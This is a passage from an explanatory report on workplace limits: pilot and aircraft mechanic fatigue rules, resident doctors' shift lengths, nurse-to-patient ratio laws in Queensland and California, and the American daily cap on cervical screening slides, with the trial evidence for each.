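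Limits based on starting time do not fully address late finishes. A pilot who reports at 11:30 for two flights may work for 14 hours and finish at 1:30 the next morning. *Early starts and late finishes both reduce alertness and performance* (2022) reports both effects in a study of 95 short-haul pilots.

It is unclear how much Part 117 has improved safety. NASA researchers followed 159 short-haul pilots at four airlines through 1,921 flights under the rule. The Air Line Pilots Association's *NASA Study Highlights Short Haul Pilot Fatigue Issues* (2026) reports that their duty periods averaged about 8.5 hours and their time off about 17, with few rests near the ten-hour minimum. The researchers found that many of the airlines' union agreements were stricter than the law, so the agreements often set these pilots' actual limits. The study has no measurements from before 2014, so it cannot show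 whether the rule made pilots less tired.

Monthly flying hours may matter as well as long days. *Working hours associated with unintentional sleep at work among airline pilots* reports a survey in which 58% of pilots said they had fallen asleep unintentionally while in command of an aircraft. The odds were 78% higher for those who flew more than 65 hours a month, a threshold well below the American limit of 100 hours in 28 days. The answers were self-reported, and pilots who flew longer hours may have differed from the others in other ways.

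For mechanics, the best evidence concerns sleep and the time of day. Signal, van den Berg and Mulrine (2019) surveyed 966 maintenance staff at a large airline for *Personal and Work Factors That Predict Fatigue-Related Errors in Aircraft Maintenance Engineering*. In the previous month, 22% had made an error at work that they blamed on tiredness. In some groups, sleeping less than 6.5 hours a day raised the odds of such an error fivefold. Unexpected roster changes also raised the odds. Among those who worked more than 50 hours a week, 31% were excessively sleepy during the day, compared with 17% of those who worked fewer hours. The survey measured shift length less directly than weekly hours, and tired people may be more likely to blame tiredness for their mistakes.

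Earlier research cited by Signal and her colleagues avoids some of these problems by counting errors around the clock. After adjusting for the number of people at work, it found that errors peaked between 02:00 and 03:00. A weekly day off does little to reduce this peak, whereas the pilots' table at least sets shorter limits for duty that starts at night.

Five people died in 2011 when a helicopter crashed near Las Vegas because of faulty maintenance that a later inspection had missed. Key, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) note in *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* that the NTSB listed fatigue, work scheduling and unclear documents among the contributing factors. Both technicians involved in a 2013 Airbus A319 incident at Heathrow were working overtime because of a staff shortage. An hours limit would have prevented them from working overtime, but the airline would still have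 needed someone to do the work.

### Measuring fatigue instead of counting hours

An airline can exceed Part 117's limits if the FAA approves its fatigue risk management system. The eCFR's *§ 117.7 Fatigue risk management system* requires the system to protect against fatigue-related accidents at least as well as the fixed limits do. The airline typically tests a proposed schedule by recording pilots' sleep, asking how tired they feel and measuring their reaction times. It compares the results with those from a schedule within the limits, and continues to collect data if the FAA approves the change.

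Fixed limits can be crude. A pilot with four flights who reports at 4:59 a.m. may work up to 10 hours, but one who reports a minute later may work up to 12. Fixed limits can also cause unforeseen problems. On long flights with three pilots, Part 117 requires the pilot who will land to take the last rest break. Pilots complained that on medium-length routes this break was sometimes short and coincided with cabin service, which made it hard to sleep. ALPA's *Staying Sharp in the Skies* (2024) describes how NASA and Washington State University set up a study of sleep and alertness on these flights. An airline with good measurements could show that a different order of breaks was safer.

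Mechanics may benefit even more, because managers can change the work as well as the hours. They can avoid scheduling flight-control repairs in the early morning and have a rested colleague check work done at night. They can also stop one tired person from doing the same job on both engines of an aircraft, which limits the harm from a mistake even if it doesn't prevent one.

The main worry is that the airline that saves money by exceeding a limit also collects the evidence that exceeding it is safe. Accidents are too rare to prove that it is as safe as keeping to the limit, so the airline has to rely on indirect measures, and the threshold for what counts as safe is open to argument. Werfelman describes scheduling software that gives each roster a fatigue score of up to 140, with anything below 80 considered generally safe. Research for America's railroad regulator found signs of risk at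 scores as low as 60. A company that uses a threshold of 80 can approve rosters that a threshold of 60 would rule out.

These systems also need people to report that they are tired, because if they stay silent, the data will make a bad schedule look acceptable. *Fatigue experiences and culture in Australian commercial air transport pilots*, a survey by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, found that more than 90% of pilots had a formal way to withdraw from duty because of fatigue. About a third had done so in the past year, but they generally felt that it had made a bad impression on management. *Fatigue* (2026), from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, warns that some mechanics may avoid reporting fatigue for fear of losing income.

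The written safeguards are also weaker for cargo airlines, which may still use older rules. In those rules, the eCFR's *§ 121.495 Fatigue risk management system* requires FAA approval to exceed a limit but omits the explicit test of equivalent safety. The FAA can still require that test before it approves a system.

The NTSB holds that fatigue management should supplement fixed limits, not replace them. The FAA research report on mechanics similarly suggested using hours limits as outer bounds, with scientific scheduling inside them. Pilots at American passenger airlines have a similar arrangement, although an approved fatigue management system can change the limits. American mechanics would first need a limit on shift length and a rule that counts days off over a rolling month.

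## Hospital limits on doctors' hours and on patients per nurse

Hospitals have limited how long doctors work and how many patients each nurse looks after. Randomised trials of the limits on doctors' hours have had conflicting results. In a trial at six American intensive care units, doctors on shorter shifts made serious errors more often, probably in part because each doctor had more patients. The evidence for limits on patients per nurse is more consistent, but it comes from studies without random assignment.

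### Sixteen-hour shifts come and go

After medical school, American doctors train in hospitals for several years as residents, called interns in their first year. Residents treat patients under the supervision of senior doctors, and many regularly work shifts of 24 hours or more.

In July 2003 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits training programmes, limited residents to 80 hours a week and 24-hour shifts, plus up to six more hours for certain duties. The National Academy of Medicine recommended a 16-hour maximum shift in 2008, and the ACGME adopted this for interns only in 2011. It withdrew the rule in 2017 and again allowed all residents to work 24 to 28 hours at a stretch. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, attribute the reversal to evidence that shorter shifts disrupted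 teams and increased handovers. Europe has a weekly limit of 48 hours, enforced in health care since 2009.

Programmes can average the 80-hour limit over four weeks, so a resident may work 100 hours in each of two weeks and 60 in each of the other two. The advocacy group Public Citizen complained in 2004 that the rules allowed up to 88 hours a week and included no fines for programmes that broke them.

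The limit on hours is also the same however many patients a resident has. The National Academy of Medicine had warned against cutting hours without paying for enough staff, but the ACGME's 2011 rules came with no firm limit on workload and no money for extra doctors.

### The Boston trial of 2004

Interns' own reports suggest that long shifts cause errors. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (Barger, Ayas and colleagues, 2006) draws on 17,003 monthly surveys from 2,737 interns. The interns reported a significant error that they blamed on fatigue in 3.8% of months without a shift of 24 hours or more, 9.8% of months with one to four such shifts, and 16% of months with five or more.

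Longer hours would account for some of this increase. Interns averaged 55.5 hours a week in months without long shifts and 79.3 in months with five or more, an increase of 43%. Barger and colleagues compared each intern's months with one another and found that the odds of a fatigue-related error rose more than sevenfold. The odds of an error with another cause rose by about 40%, roughly in line with the hours. But the interns, like the aircraft maintenance staff surveyed by Signal and her colleagues, judged for themselves which errors fatigue had caused.

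Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, had doctors follow interns day and night and record their mistakes. The trial took place in two ten-bed intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, three interns covered a unit and could be on duty for up to 34 hours in a row. On the new schedule, four interns covered it in shifts of about 16 hours. Each intern worked three weeks on each schedule, with the unit for each schedule assigned at random. Two reviewers who did not know the schedule then classified every suspected error.

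Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one, a 26% reduction. (A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day, and a serious error is one that harms a patient or easily could.) Serious diagnostic errors fell from 18.6 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days.

The rate of preventable injuries hardly differed, at 38.6 per 1,000 patient-days on the new schedule and 38.5 on the old. Osborne and Parshuram (2014), in *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, cite this as a reason to doubt that tired residents do much harm. The trial was too small to settle the point, with only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in the preventable injuries that interns caused.

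The Boston trial also changed more than shift length. It added a fourth intern, which kept each doctor's workload about the same, and an hour of overlap every evening for interns to brief each other. A hospital that adopted the 16-hour shifts without the extra intern or the overlap would be using an arrangement the trial did not test.

### Two trials that compared rules

The FIRST trial randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes either to keep the 2011 rules or to drop the limits on shift length and the minimum time off between shifts. According to AHRQ PSNet's *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (2017), the second group, the flexible programmes, essentially followed the earlier standard, so the 80-hour week still applied. The trial covered 138,691 patients in 2014 and 2015. In the flexible programmes, 9.1% of patients died or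 had a serious complication within 30 days of surgery, compared with 9.0% in the programmes that kept the 2011 rules. The results make it unlikely that the flexible rules raised the odds of these outcomes by more than about 6%.

The iCOMPARE trial similarly assigned internal medicine training programmes to allow or prohibit extended shifts, and found no difference in deaths. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues considered the trial too small to rule out an important difference (*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, 2020). They also observed that first-year surgical residents spend most of their time outside the operating room, so surgical complications may be a poor measure of how well they work when tired.

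FIRST and iCOMPARE tested a rule that each programme decided how to follow, whereas the Boston trial tested a particular schedule. The FIRST researchers did not record how many patients each resident had. If shorter shifts made residents less tired but gave them more to do, the two effects could have cancelled out. It is equally possible that shift length makes little difference to deaths, which also depend on nurses, senior doctors and how ill the patients are.

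### More sleep and more errors in ROSTERS

The ROSTERS trial (Landrigan and colleagues, 2020) recorded workload. Six paediatric intensive care units used two schedules in random order, each for eight months after a four-month adjustment period. One schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more, and the other rotated residents through day and night shifts of at most 16 hours. Doctors observed the residents for 72,102 hours.

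Residents on the shorter shifts slept nearly four hours more a week and did better on tests of attention. Yet they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79.0 on the long shifts. After adjustment for differences between units and periods, the rate of serious errors was 53% higher on the shorter shifts (relative risk 1.53, 95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72).

The average number of patients per resident had risen from 6.7 to 8.8. A hypothetical hospital with 60 patients and 21 residents shows how shorter shifts can have this effect. If each resident works 80 hours a week, together they supply 1,680 hours. A week has 168 hours, so on average 10 residents are on duty, with 6 patients each. If the hospital moves everyone to four 16-hour shifts a week, or 64 hours, the residents supply 1,344 hours, so on average 8 are on duty, with 7.5 patients each. If the hospital also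 sets aside an hour of each shift for handovers, each resident has 60 hours a week for other work, and the load rises to 8 patients per resident.

| Schedule | Residents | Weekly hours each for patient care | Average number at work | Patients per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shifts | 21 | 80 | 10 | 6 |
| 16-hour shifts | 21 | 64 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 16-hour shifts with an hour for handover | 21 | 60 | 7.5 | 8 |
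| The same, with more staff | 28 | 60 | 10 | 6 |

The hospital needs 28 residents, a third more than before, to get back to 6 patients per resident. The Boston trial also increased staffing by a third, from three interns to four. The example spreads residents evenly over day and night and leaves out handovers on the long shifts, so a real roster would give somewhat different numbers.

Shorter hours explain only part of the increase in patients per resident in the ROSTERS trial. Residents' working weeks fell by about a tenth, from 68.4 hours to 61.9, and the units had 7% more patient-days on the new schedule. Together these changes would have raised the number of patients per resident by about 18%, but it rose by 31%. Much of the rest probably came from how the units drew up their rosters, which they were free to decide themselves.

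### What adjusting for workload can show

Landrigan and colleagues reanalysed the ROSTERS results to estimate what shorter shifts would have done if residents had kept the same number of patients. The increase in errors disappeared in two versions of the analysis but not in the third.

| How the analysis treated patients per resident | Relative risk of a serious error on shorter shifts |
|---|---|
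| No adjustment | 1.53 |
| As a continuous number | 0.54 |
| In four groups | 0.74 |
| In three groups | 1.32 |

A relative risk of 0.54 would mean that shorter shifts nearly halved errors, and 1.32 would mean that shorter shifts raised errors by about a third. The answer changes this much with how the researchers group the numbers, which shows that the data are too thin to settle it. The trial has only twelve average loads, one for each of the six units on each schedule, and other differences between the units can easily distort a pattern in so few values.

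Researchers usually adjust for factors that happen to differ between groups, such as patients' ages, but in ROSTERS the heavier load was largely a consequence of the new schedule. Adjusting for the load therefore estimates what would happen if hospitals shortened shifts and hired enough doctors to keep the load constant. For a hospital that shortens shifts without hiring, the unadjusted 1.53 is more relevant.

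The differences between units support the workload explanation better than the adjusted figures do. The three units where residents already had the most patients got worse on shorter shifts. The unit with the lightest load improved greatly, with a relative risk of 0.24. This fits the Boston result, where errors fell while the load stayed constant. But the researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the units also differed in supervision and in other ways.

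Errors by other staff, whose schedules the trial had not changed, are harder to explain. Subtracting the residents' errors from the unit totals leaves about 53 per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 84 on the shorter ones, an increase of around 60%. Overstretched residents may have passed work on to colleagues or caught fewer of their mistakes. The observers also knew which schedule was in use, which may have affected how many errors they recorded, although the reviewers who classified the errors did not know. In either case, the number of patients per resident may not fully explain the results.

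ROSTERS is good evidence that an hours limit can fail when it comes with a heavier workload. It is much weaker evidence that the workload caused the failure, and it cannot show how safe shorter shifts would be with enough staff.

### The cost of more handovers

When doctors go off duty, they hand over patients who still need care to another doctor, and they may forget to pass on some information. Limits on pilots' hours avoid this problem on most flights, because the flight ends before the crew goes off duty.

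A patient who stays five days goes through about five handovers if doctors change over once a day, and about ten if they change over twice a day. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover has a 2% chance of losing something important, such as a test result that somebody still has to check. The chance of losing at least one such detail during the stay is then about 10% with five handovers and about 18% with ten.

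Continuity of care matters even when no information is lost at handover. Osborne and Parshuram argue that doctors who do not know a patient well may put off decisions or order more tests. In FIRST, 46.3% of residents under the standard rules reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 32.0% under the flexible rules. The standard rules also made residents more likely to leave during an operation (13.2% compared with 7.0%).

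Hospitals can probably reduce the harm from handovers. Errors fell in Boston although handovers increased, perhaps because the interns had an hour of overlap. In ROSTERS, more patients changed doctors each evening at all six units, but only three units got worse. The researchers found no obvious link between a unit's handover methods and its results, though they may have missed differences in how well staff used those methods.

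### Does the wider evidence favour shorter shifts?

Daitch and colleagues reviewed 108 studies of shorter shifts published up to January 2024, eight of them randomised trials. Shifts of 16 hours or less were associated with 16% lower odds of death within 30 days. The two randomised trials that measured deaths showed no such benefit, with a combined relative risk of 1.02 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.05).

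The randomised result deserves more weight. Many of the other studies compared patients before and after a rule change, and the review combined their raw figures without adjusting for differences between patients. Osborne and Parshuram point out that results were improving over time in hospitals with and without residents, so almost any new rule would have appeared to help. When Daitch and colleagues left out studies that ran for more than five years, the apparent benefit for non-surgical patients disappeared. They also found no significant effect on complications.

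Shorter shifts have clearer benefits for doctors than for patients. A study in the review linked the 2011 limits to 24% fewer car crashes among first-year residents and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments. Residents' safety may be reason enough to limit their hours, even if patients do no better.

However, rules do not always make doctors less tired. Some trials in the review found no difference in sleepiness between residents on shorter and longer shifts. Osborne and Parshuram calculated that interns in the Boston trial gained only about 20 minutes of sleep for each hour taken off their schedule.

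### Queensland's limit on patients per nurse

In July 2016 the Australian state of Queensland limited the number of patients per nurse on adult medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021) gives the limits as an average of four patients per nurse on morning and afternoon shifts and seven at night. Because the limits are averages, a ward can comply while one nurse has six patients and another has two.

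*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others in the state that the law did not cover. It used records of 231,902 patients from before the law and 257,253 from 2018. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with the limit. They rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, although this could easily be due to chance. Readmissions within a week rose by 6% in the comparison hospitals and did not change in those with the limit. Stays shortened in both groups, but by more where the limit applied.

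Dividing the two changes in mortality (0.89 by 1.07) suggests that the odds of death fell by about 17% relative to the comparison hospitals. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a plausible range of 7 to 26%.

Better staffing may not account for all of the 17% reduction. McHugh and colleagues estimate that one fewer patient per nurse lowers the odds of death by 7%, so a 17% reduction would take about two and a half fewer patients per nurse. Staffing did improve, mostly in the hospitals with the limit. Among 36 hospitals with reliable figures, the number with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell from 30 to 21. The 7% estimate is imprecise, so a smaller improvement could have been enough, but other differences between the two groups may also have contributed.

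Wang and Guo (2021), in *Greater nurse staffing may improve patient outcomes and reduce costs*, note that the government did not choose the hospitals at random and that the hospitals with the limit had sicker patients at the start. Regression to the mean is less of a concern than with small accident counts, because these hospitals treated more than 140,000 of the patients in the first period. The staffing figures come from surveys that only 32% of nurses answered before the law and 27% afterwards. Death records do not depend on those surveys, so the low response weakens the estimate per patient more than the comparison between hospitals.

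The comparison also assumes that the law did not affect the other hospitals. If hospitals under the limit had recruited nurses from those hospitals, care there could have worsened, and the gap would overstate the benefit to the state as a whole.

### California's missing improvement

California passed a similar law much earlier and required hospitals to comply by January 2004. He, Staggs and colleagues report in *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* (2016) that over ten years later, researchers had found no evidence that the law improved the quality of care.

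They suggest that the studies may have missed an improvement because results in a single ward vary so much from quarter to quarter. Among 1,240 US hospital units with complete records, only 4.5% showed a statistically significant seasonal pattern in patients' falls, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But a seasonal pattern was visible when He and colleagues combined the units. Studies of individual hospitals could have missed the effect of California's law in the same way.

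Staffing was also improving elsewhere, with nursing hours per patient on general wards in American hospitals rising by 11.5% between 2004 and 2011. This may have reduced the difference between California and other states. Both points explain how a real benefit could have gone undetected, but they are not evidence of one, so California's experience is still a reason for caution about Queensland's.

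### Sicker patients and less qualified staff

Hospitals with more nurses often differ in other ways, such as better equipment or healthier patients. Studies that compare patients at a single point in time have trouble separating the effect of having more nurses from the effects of these differences.

A recent Spanish study has a particularly large estimate and shows this problem particularly clearly. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* (Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues, 2025) examined 183,085 patients at eight public hospitals in Catalonia in 2016 and 2017. It divided the nursing hours available to each patient by the hours the patient's condition required. On average, patients had 65.5% of the hours they needed. Those with more than 90% had a 59% lower risk of dying in hospital.

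Healthier patients score higher on this measure even when staffing is the same. On a ward that provides 2.6 hours of nursing per patient each day, someone who needs 2.5 hours is fully covered, while someone who needs 7 gets only 37% of the care they need. Patients with infections averaged 43%. Juvé-Udina and colleagues adjusted for age, the reason for admission and several other factors, but these may not capture how ill each patient was. Some of the 59% therefore probably reflects illness, although there was a real shortage of nurses.

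A newer single-hospital study from Spain, *Relationship Between the Nurse–Patient Ratio and Adverse Events in Conventional Hospitalization Units*, also finds more deaths where nurses have more patients. It relies on simple correlations, so it does not resolve the problem.

Comparing each ward with itself on different days avoids many of these difficulties. Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, did this for 138,133 patients on 32 wards in a large English hospital organisation. A patient's risk of death was 3% higher for each of their first five days on which the ward had fewer registered nurse hours per patient than its own average. Differences between hospitals cannot explain this result, because every patient was in the same one.

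A 3% increase is small for any one patient. Since 4.1% of the patients died, it amounts to roughly one extra death for every 800 patients who have such a day. The risk adds up because patients spent an average of nearly two of their first five days on wards with below-average staffing.

Griffiths and colleagues found no association between staffing and how ill patients were on admission, which makes it less likely that the link arose because sicker patients arrived on days with fewer nurses. The link also held after they allowed for weekends, when there may be fewer doctors too. These results make a causal effect fairly likely, though a study of one organisation's records cannot rule out every other explanation.

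The same study bears on whether hospitals can replace nurses with less qualified staff. Registered nurses in England have a university qualification or its equivalent, while nursing assistants need no formal training. Each additional hour of registered nursing per patient over the first five days was associated with a 3% lower risk of death, while an additional hour from an assistant was not associated with any reduction. But deaths were also higher on days with fewer assistants than usual, so a hospital should not simply cut assistants to pay for nurses, because the nurses might then have to do the assistants' work. A limit that counted assistants as nurses would be easy to meet but would probably lose much of the benefit.

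### Cost, rigidity and the choice of number

A limit on patients per nurse is expensive because it requires a hospital to employ more nurses whether or not a ward is busy. McHugh and colleagues report, however, that in Queensland's hospitals the costs avoided through shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

Most of that saving comes from fewer days in hospital. *Nurse to patient ratios have saved lives in Queensland*, an article in the nursing journal ANMJ, values the 29,200 days avoided at $54 million to $81 million, and the 255 readmissions avoided at no more than $2.4 million. An empty bed saves a hospital much less than its average daily cost unless the hospital can also reduce staff or close the ward. If another patient takes the bed, the hospital provides more treatment for the same money, which is valuable but does not help pay for nurses'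 wages. The researchers also estimate that the law prevented 145 deaths, which would justify considerable spending even without savings.

The number of patients per nurse is a crude measure of work. Four patients recovering from minor surgery may need less care than two with pneumonia. The measure also leaves out turnover. A nurse with four patients who discharges two and admits two more has looked after six people that day. Griffiths and colleagues found a 5% higher risk of death for each day on which admissions per nurse were more than 25% above the ward's average.

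Queensland treats its nurse-to-patient ratio as a minimum and still uses an existing planning system to decide when a ward needs more nurses. This meets the objection that some patients need extra care, but it does not help a manager who believes a quiet ward could safely have fewer nurses. Twelve American states chose more flexible laws than California's, requiring hospitals to set up staffing committees or disclose their staffing levels.

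In the English study, risk changed fairly steadily with nursing hours, and more complicated curves did not fit the data better, so there is no sign that four patients per nurse is a safety threshold. As with pilots' hours, the evidence for limiting patients per nurse is stronger than the evidence for the exact limit. A somewhat looser limit would probably lose some of the benefit without making wards suddenly dangerous.

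Shortages are the hardest practical problem. A hospital that cannot recruit enough nurses has to close beds or break the rule. If it closes beds, patients may wait in the emergency department or at home, and any harm they suffer there will not appear in the ward's figures. Rule-breaking can become common. *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*, a study of surgical patients in South Korea, found that 32.3% of the hospitals studied did not meet the country's legal nursing standard, which the paper described as low by international comparison.

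### Limiting hours and load together

In France, *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* (Terzi, Thiery and colleagues, 2025) recommends that intensive care doctors work no more than 16 hours continuously and each cover at most six beds during the day. French law allows 24 hours of continuous work and sets no required number of doctors for intensive care units.

The panel gave its 16-hour limit the highest grade of evidence but based its six-bed limit on expert opinion. The high grade looks generous because the residents in ROSTERS who worked shifts of 16 hours or less made more errors. The panel's caution about the bed limit is reasonable. A British study of almost 50,000 patients linked the number of patients per intensive care doctor to deaths, but the panel concluded that deaths change only when the number is extreme.

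Even without precise numbers, hospitals have a practical reason to limit both shift length and patients per doctor. If a hospital shortens shifts without recruiting, the limit on patients per doctor makes the shortage visible at once, and managers then have to hire more doctors or admit fewer patients. The French proposal is weakest at night and on weekends, when it allows one doctor for up to 14 intensive care beds, more than twice the daytime number.

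## The daily limit on cervical slides read by one screener

American law limits one person to examining 100 cervical screening slides in 24 hours. Regulators chose the number without good data, and later let screeners read up to 200 slides a day with machines that pick out suspicious areas. In two small experiments, screeners who used these machines to work faster made fewer full checks and found fewer abnormalities, although their average pace was within the limit. A newer AI-based system has done better in trials, but those trials did not test a full day at the maximum.

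### From missed cancers to a limit of 100

For a Pap test, a laboratory mounts cells from a woman's cervix on a glass slide. A screener (cytotechnologist) searches the slide under a microscope for cancer and for changes that can lead to it. A slide holds many thousands of cells, and only a handful may be abnormal. A senior colleague confirms every abnormal result, but most negative slides get no second look, so a missed abnormality can go unnoticed until the woman's next test.

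In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on several women harmed by missed abnormalities. Screeners at some of the laboratories involved read about 200 slides a day or more without machine assistance (Birdsong, 2012, *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*). The pathologist Ann Moriarty recalled laboratories that paid by the case or set quotas of over 200 slides (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, and the CDC dates the final regulations to February 1992.

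The limit of 100 slides a day halved the workloads in the worst reports, but Birdsong acknowledges that no robust data supported it. The limit was based on expert consensus, according to Gutierrez (2016) in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

### A maximum that also limits pace

The rule in the eCFR applies to the person and not the workplace, so a screener with two jobs still has one allowance. Reading 100 slides must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each. Less time at the microscope means a smaller allowance:

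maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 / 8

Someone who screens for four hours may therefore read at most 50 slides, so a laboratory cannot have one screener read 100 in a morning. The rule also forbids laboratories from using 100 as a performance target, and it allows no waivers.

Each laboratory must set an individual daily slide limit for every screener and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor bases the limit on the screener's accuracy, using a second reading of at least 10% of the slides the screener called negative and a comparison of the screener's abnormal results with the supervisor's own diagnoses.

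Enforcement depends on laboratories' own records. If a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to re-examine every slide that person read that day. Robert Bredt, who oversaw laboratory inspections for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch such a breach itself. Staff checked that nobody had passed 100 slides but did not calculate the reduced limit for screeners who worked a shorter day.

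The ban on targets is also easy to get around. Some laboratories give each screener a "productivity expectation", which the screener may find hard to distinguish from a target. Elsheikh (2015), a pathologist who led a professional task force on workload, says such an expectation is not usually considered illegal because it is individual and sets no compulsory minimum.

Moriarty believes that the limit did much to improve screening after 1988, and more than the proficiency tests introduced by the same law. That is plausible for laboratories that had been reading 200 slides a day. But laboratories also began to review past slides, adopted better ways of preparing samples and added tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. She does not separate the limit's effect from the effects of these other changes.

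### Why regulators allowed 200 slides

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and directs the screener to 22 small areas, or fields of view. It chooses them by features such as the size and darkness of cell nuclei. If all 22 look normal, the screener may report the slide as negative without examining the rest. If any field looks abnormal, the screener must manually review the whole slide. A competing system, FocalPoint GS, followed in 2008 and selects 10 fields.

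The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint. Both limits came from the manufacturers' trials, in which most screeners worked only part of a day. Elsheikh, presenting the task force's evidence, shows that the fastest ThinPrep screener's average of 230 slides a day was scaled up to an eight-hour day. That screener worked only 4.2 hours and read about 120 slides. None of the FocalPoint screeners with published results averaged more than five hours a day. Scaling these figures up to eight hours assumes that screeners need no breaks and read as well in the eighth hour as in the second.

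Elsheikh also estimated how long a screener can look at each slide. At 200 slides in eight hours, each slide gets 144 seconds. Handling the glass takes 48 seconds and computer records take 43, which leaves 53 seconds to view 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides, the screener has 197 seconds to view each slide, or about 9 per field. Doubling the number of slides therefore cuts the viewing time for each by almost three-quarters, because handling and records take the same time per slide.

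### Half slides and one-and-a-half slides

Laboratories did not know how to count a slide that needed a full review after the screener had looked at the selected fields, and inspectors from different bodies counted it differently. The FDA settled the matter in July 2010 with a safety notice, warning that exceeding the maximum makes screeners less able to detect cancer and is "a public health risk". The agency also made manufacturers revise their labels and notify customers, according to Faison (2012). Gutierrez gives the values and the minutes they imply.

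| Type of review | Counts as | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Full manual review only | 1 | 4.8 |
| Selected fields, then full review | 1.5 | 7.2 |

The total may not exceed 100 units in a day of at least eight hours. For example, a screener reads 145 slides, of which 120 need only the selected fields and 25 also need a full review:

120 × 0.5 + 25 × 1.5 = 97.5 units

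At 4.8 minutes per unit, this is 468 minutes of work, so the day is legal only if the screener spends all but 12 minutes of an eight-hour day examining slides. Moriarty told Paxton that people on a full shift usually screen for 6.5 or 7 hours. The limit for seven hours is 87.5 units, so a typical screener would break it by reading these 145 slides.

The number of slides a screener may read in a day depends on the share, *f*, that get a full review. Each slide counts on average as 0.5 + *f*, so the daily maximum is 100 / (0.5 + *f*). With no full reviews the maximum is 200 slides, and with 20% it is 143. This reflects the extra work fairly well, but a slide that gets a full review uses three times as much of the allowance as one the screener passes after viewing only the selected fields, so a laboratory that wants to process more slides benefits whenever a screener decides against a full review.

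### What happened when screeners sped up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested how speed affected three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory that used the ThinPrep system. The screeners read 9,667 slides over eight weeks. They worked for three weeks at their usual pace, then three weeks as fast as they felt was safe, then two weeks with a goal about 15% higher. Colleagues re-examined every slide. The table compares the first and last phases, counting each slide as one whatever the type of review.

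| | Usual pace | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides found abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% (11 missed) | 7.0% (21 missed) |

The false-negative fraction is the share of abnormal slides that the screeners missed. Its rise was not statistically significant (P = .08), but the falls in full reviews and abnormal findings were (P < .001).

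The researchers had told the screeners that the higher goal was not a quota, but in interviews afterwards the screeners said they had set themselves quotas, and two had used timers. They stopped looking just outside the selected fields, ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to do a full review, and no longer asked colleagues about difficult slides. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. In the last phase they ran out of slides before the end of the shift and so had time to slow down, so the goal itself seems to have changed how they worked.

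The screeners' pace was also close to the legal limit. They read 118.5 slides a day and fully reviewed 20.1% of them, which comes to about 83 units under the 2010 counting rule. The maximum for the 6.7 hours a day they averaged at the microscope is 84 units. At their usual pace, they had read about 66 units a day. If the decline in accuracy was real, the legal limit would not have prevented it.

There are several reasons for doubt. The experiment had only three screeners, and the fast phase always came last, so a change in the mix of patients could have affected the results. The screeners knew that colleagues would check every slide, which may have made them less careful. The paper's counts for the individual screeners in the last phase also add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107 (8.6%), but its combined total is 300 (9.7%). A fall from 10.4% to 8.6% would happen by chance only about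 one time in 60, while a fall to 9.7% could easily be chance. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because it matches the percentages given for each screener.

Elsheikh and colleagues also report that the rise in missed cases becomes highly significant if they triple the counts to allow for a second reader finding only about 30% of misses. There probably were more misses than the second readers found, but this argument does not work because tripling small counts makes any difference look more certain without adding evidence.

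It is unclear how dangerous the lost findings were. The largest fall was in "atypical" slides, the mildest category of abnormality. Among these, the share with high-risk HPV rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, which the researchers took as a sign that hurried screeners were flagging only the more obvious cases. But atypical slides with HPV made up about 3% of all slides in both phases, so most of the lost findings were HPV-negative and less likely to lead to cancer. The 21 missed slides are more worrying, because the increase was mostly in atypical and high-grade cases, and high-grade changes are the most likely to become cancer.

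A second experiment used the same design with three screeners and the FocalPoint system. Elsheikh reported in his presentation that their pace rose from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day, while full reviews fell from 38% to 19% and abnormal findings from 15.5% to 10.5%. The false-negative fraction rose to 6.9%, though his figures for the starting level conflict. Under the 2010 rule, the faster pace counts as only about 79 units a day. The similar result at another laboratory makes chance a less likely explanation, but the fast phase came last in both experiments, which weakens the evidence.

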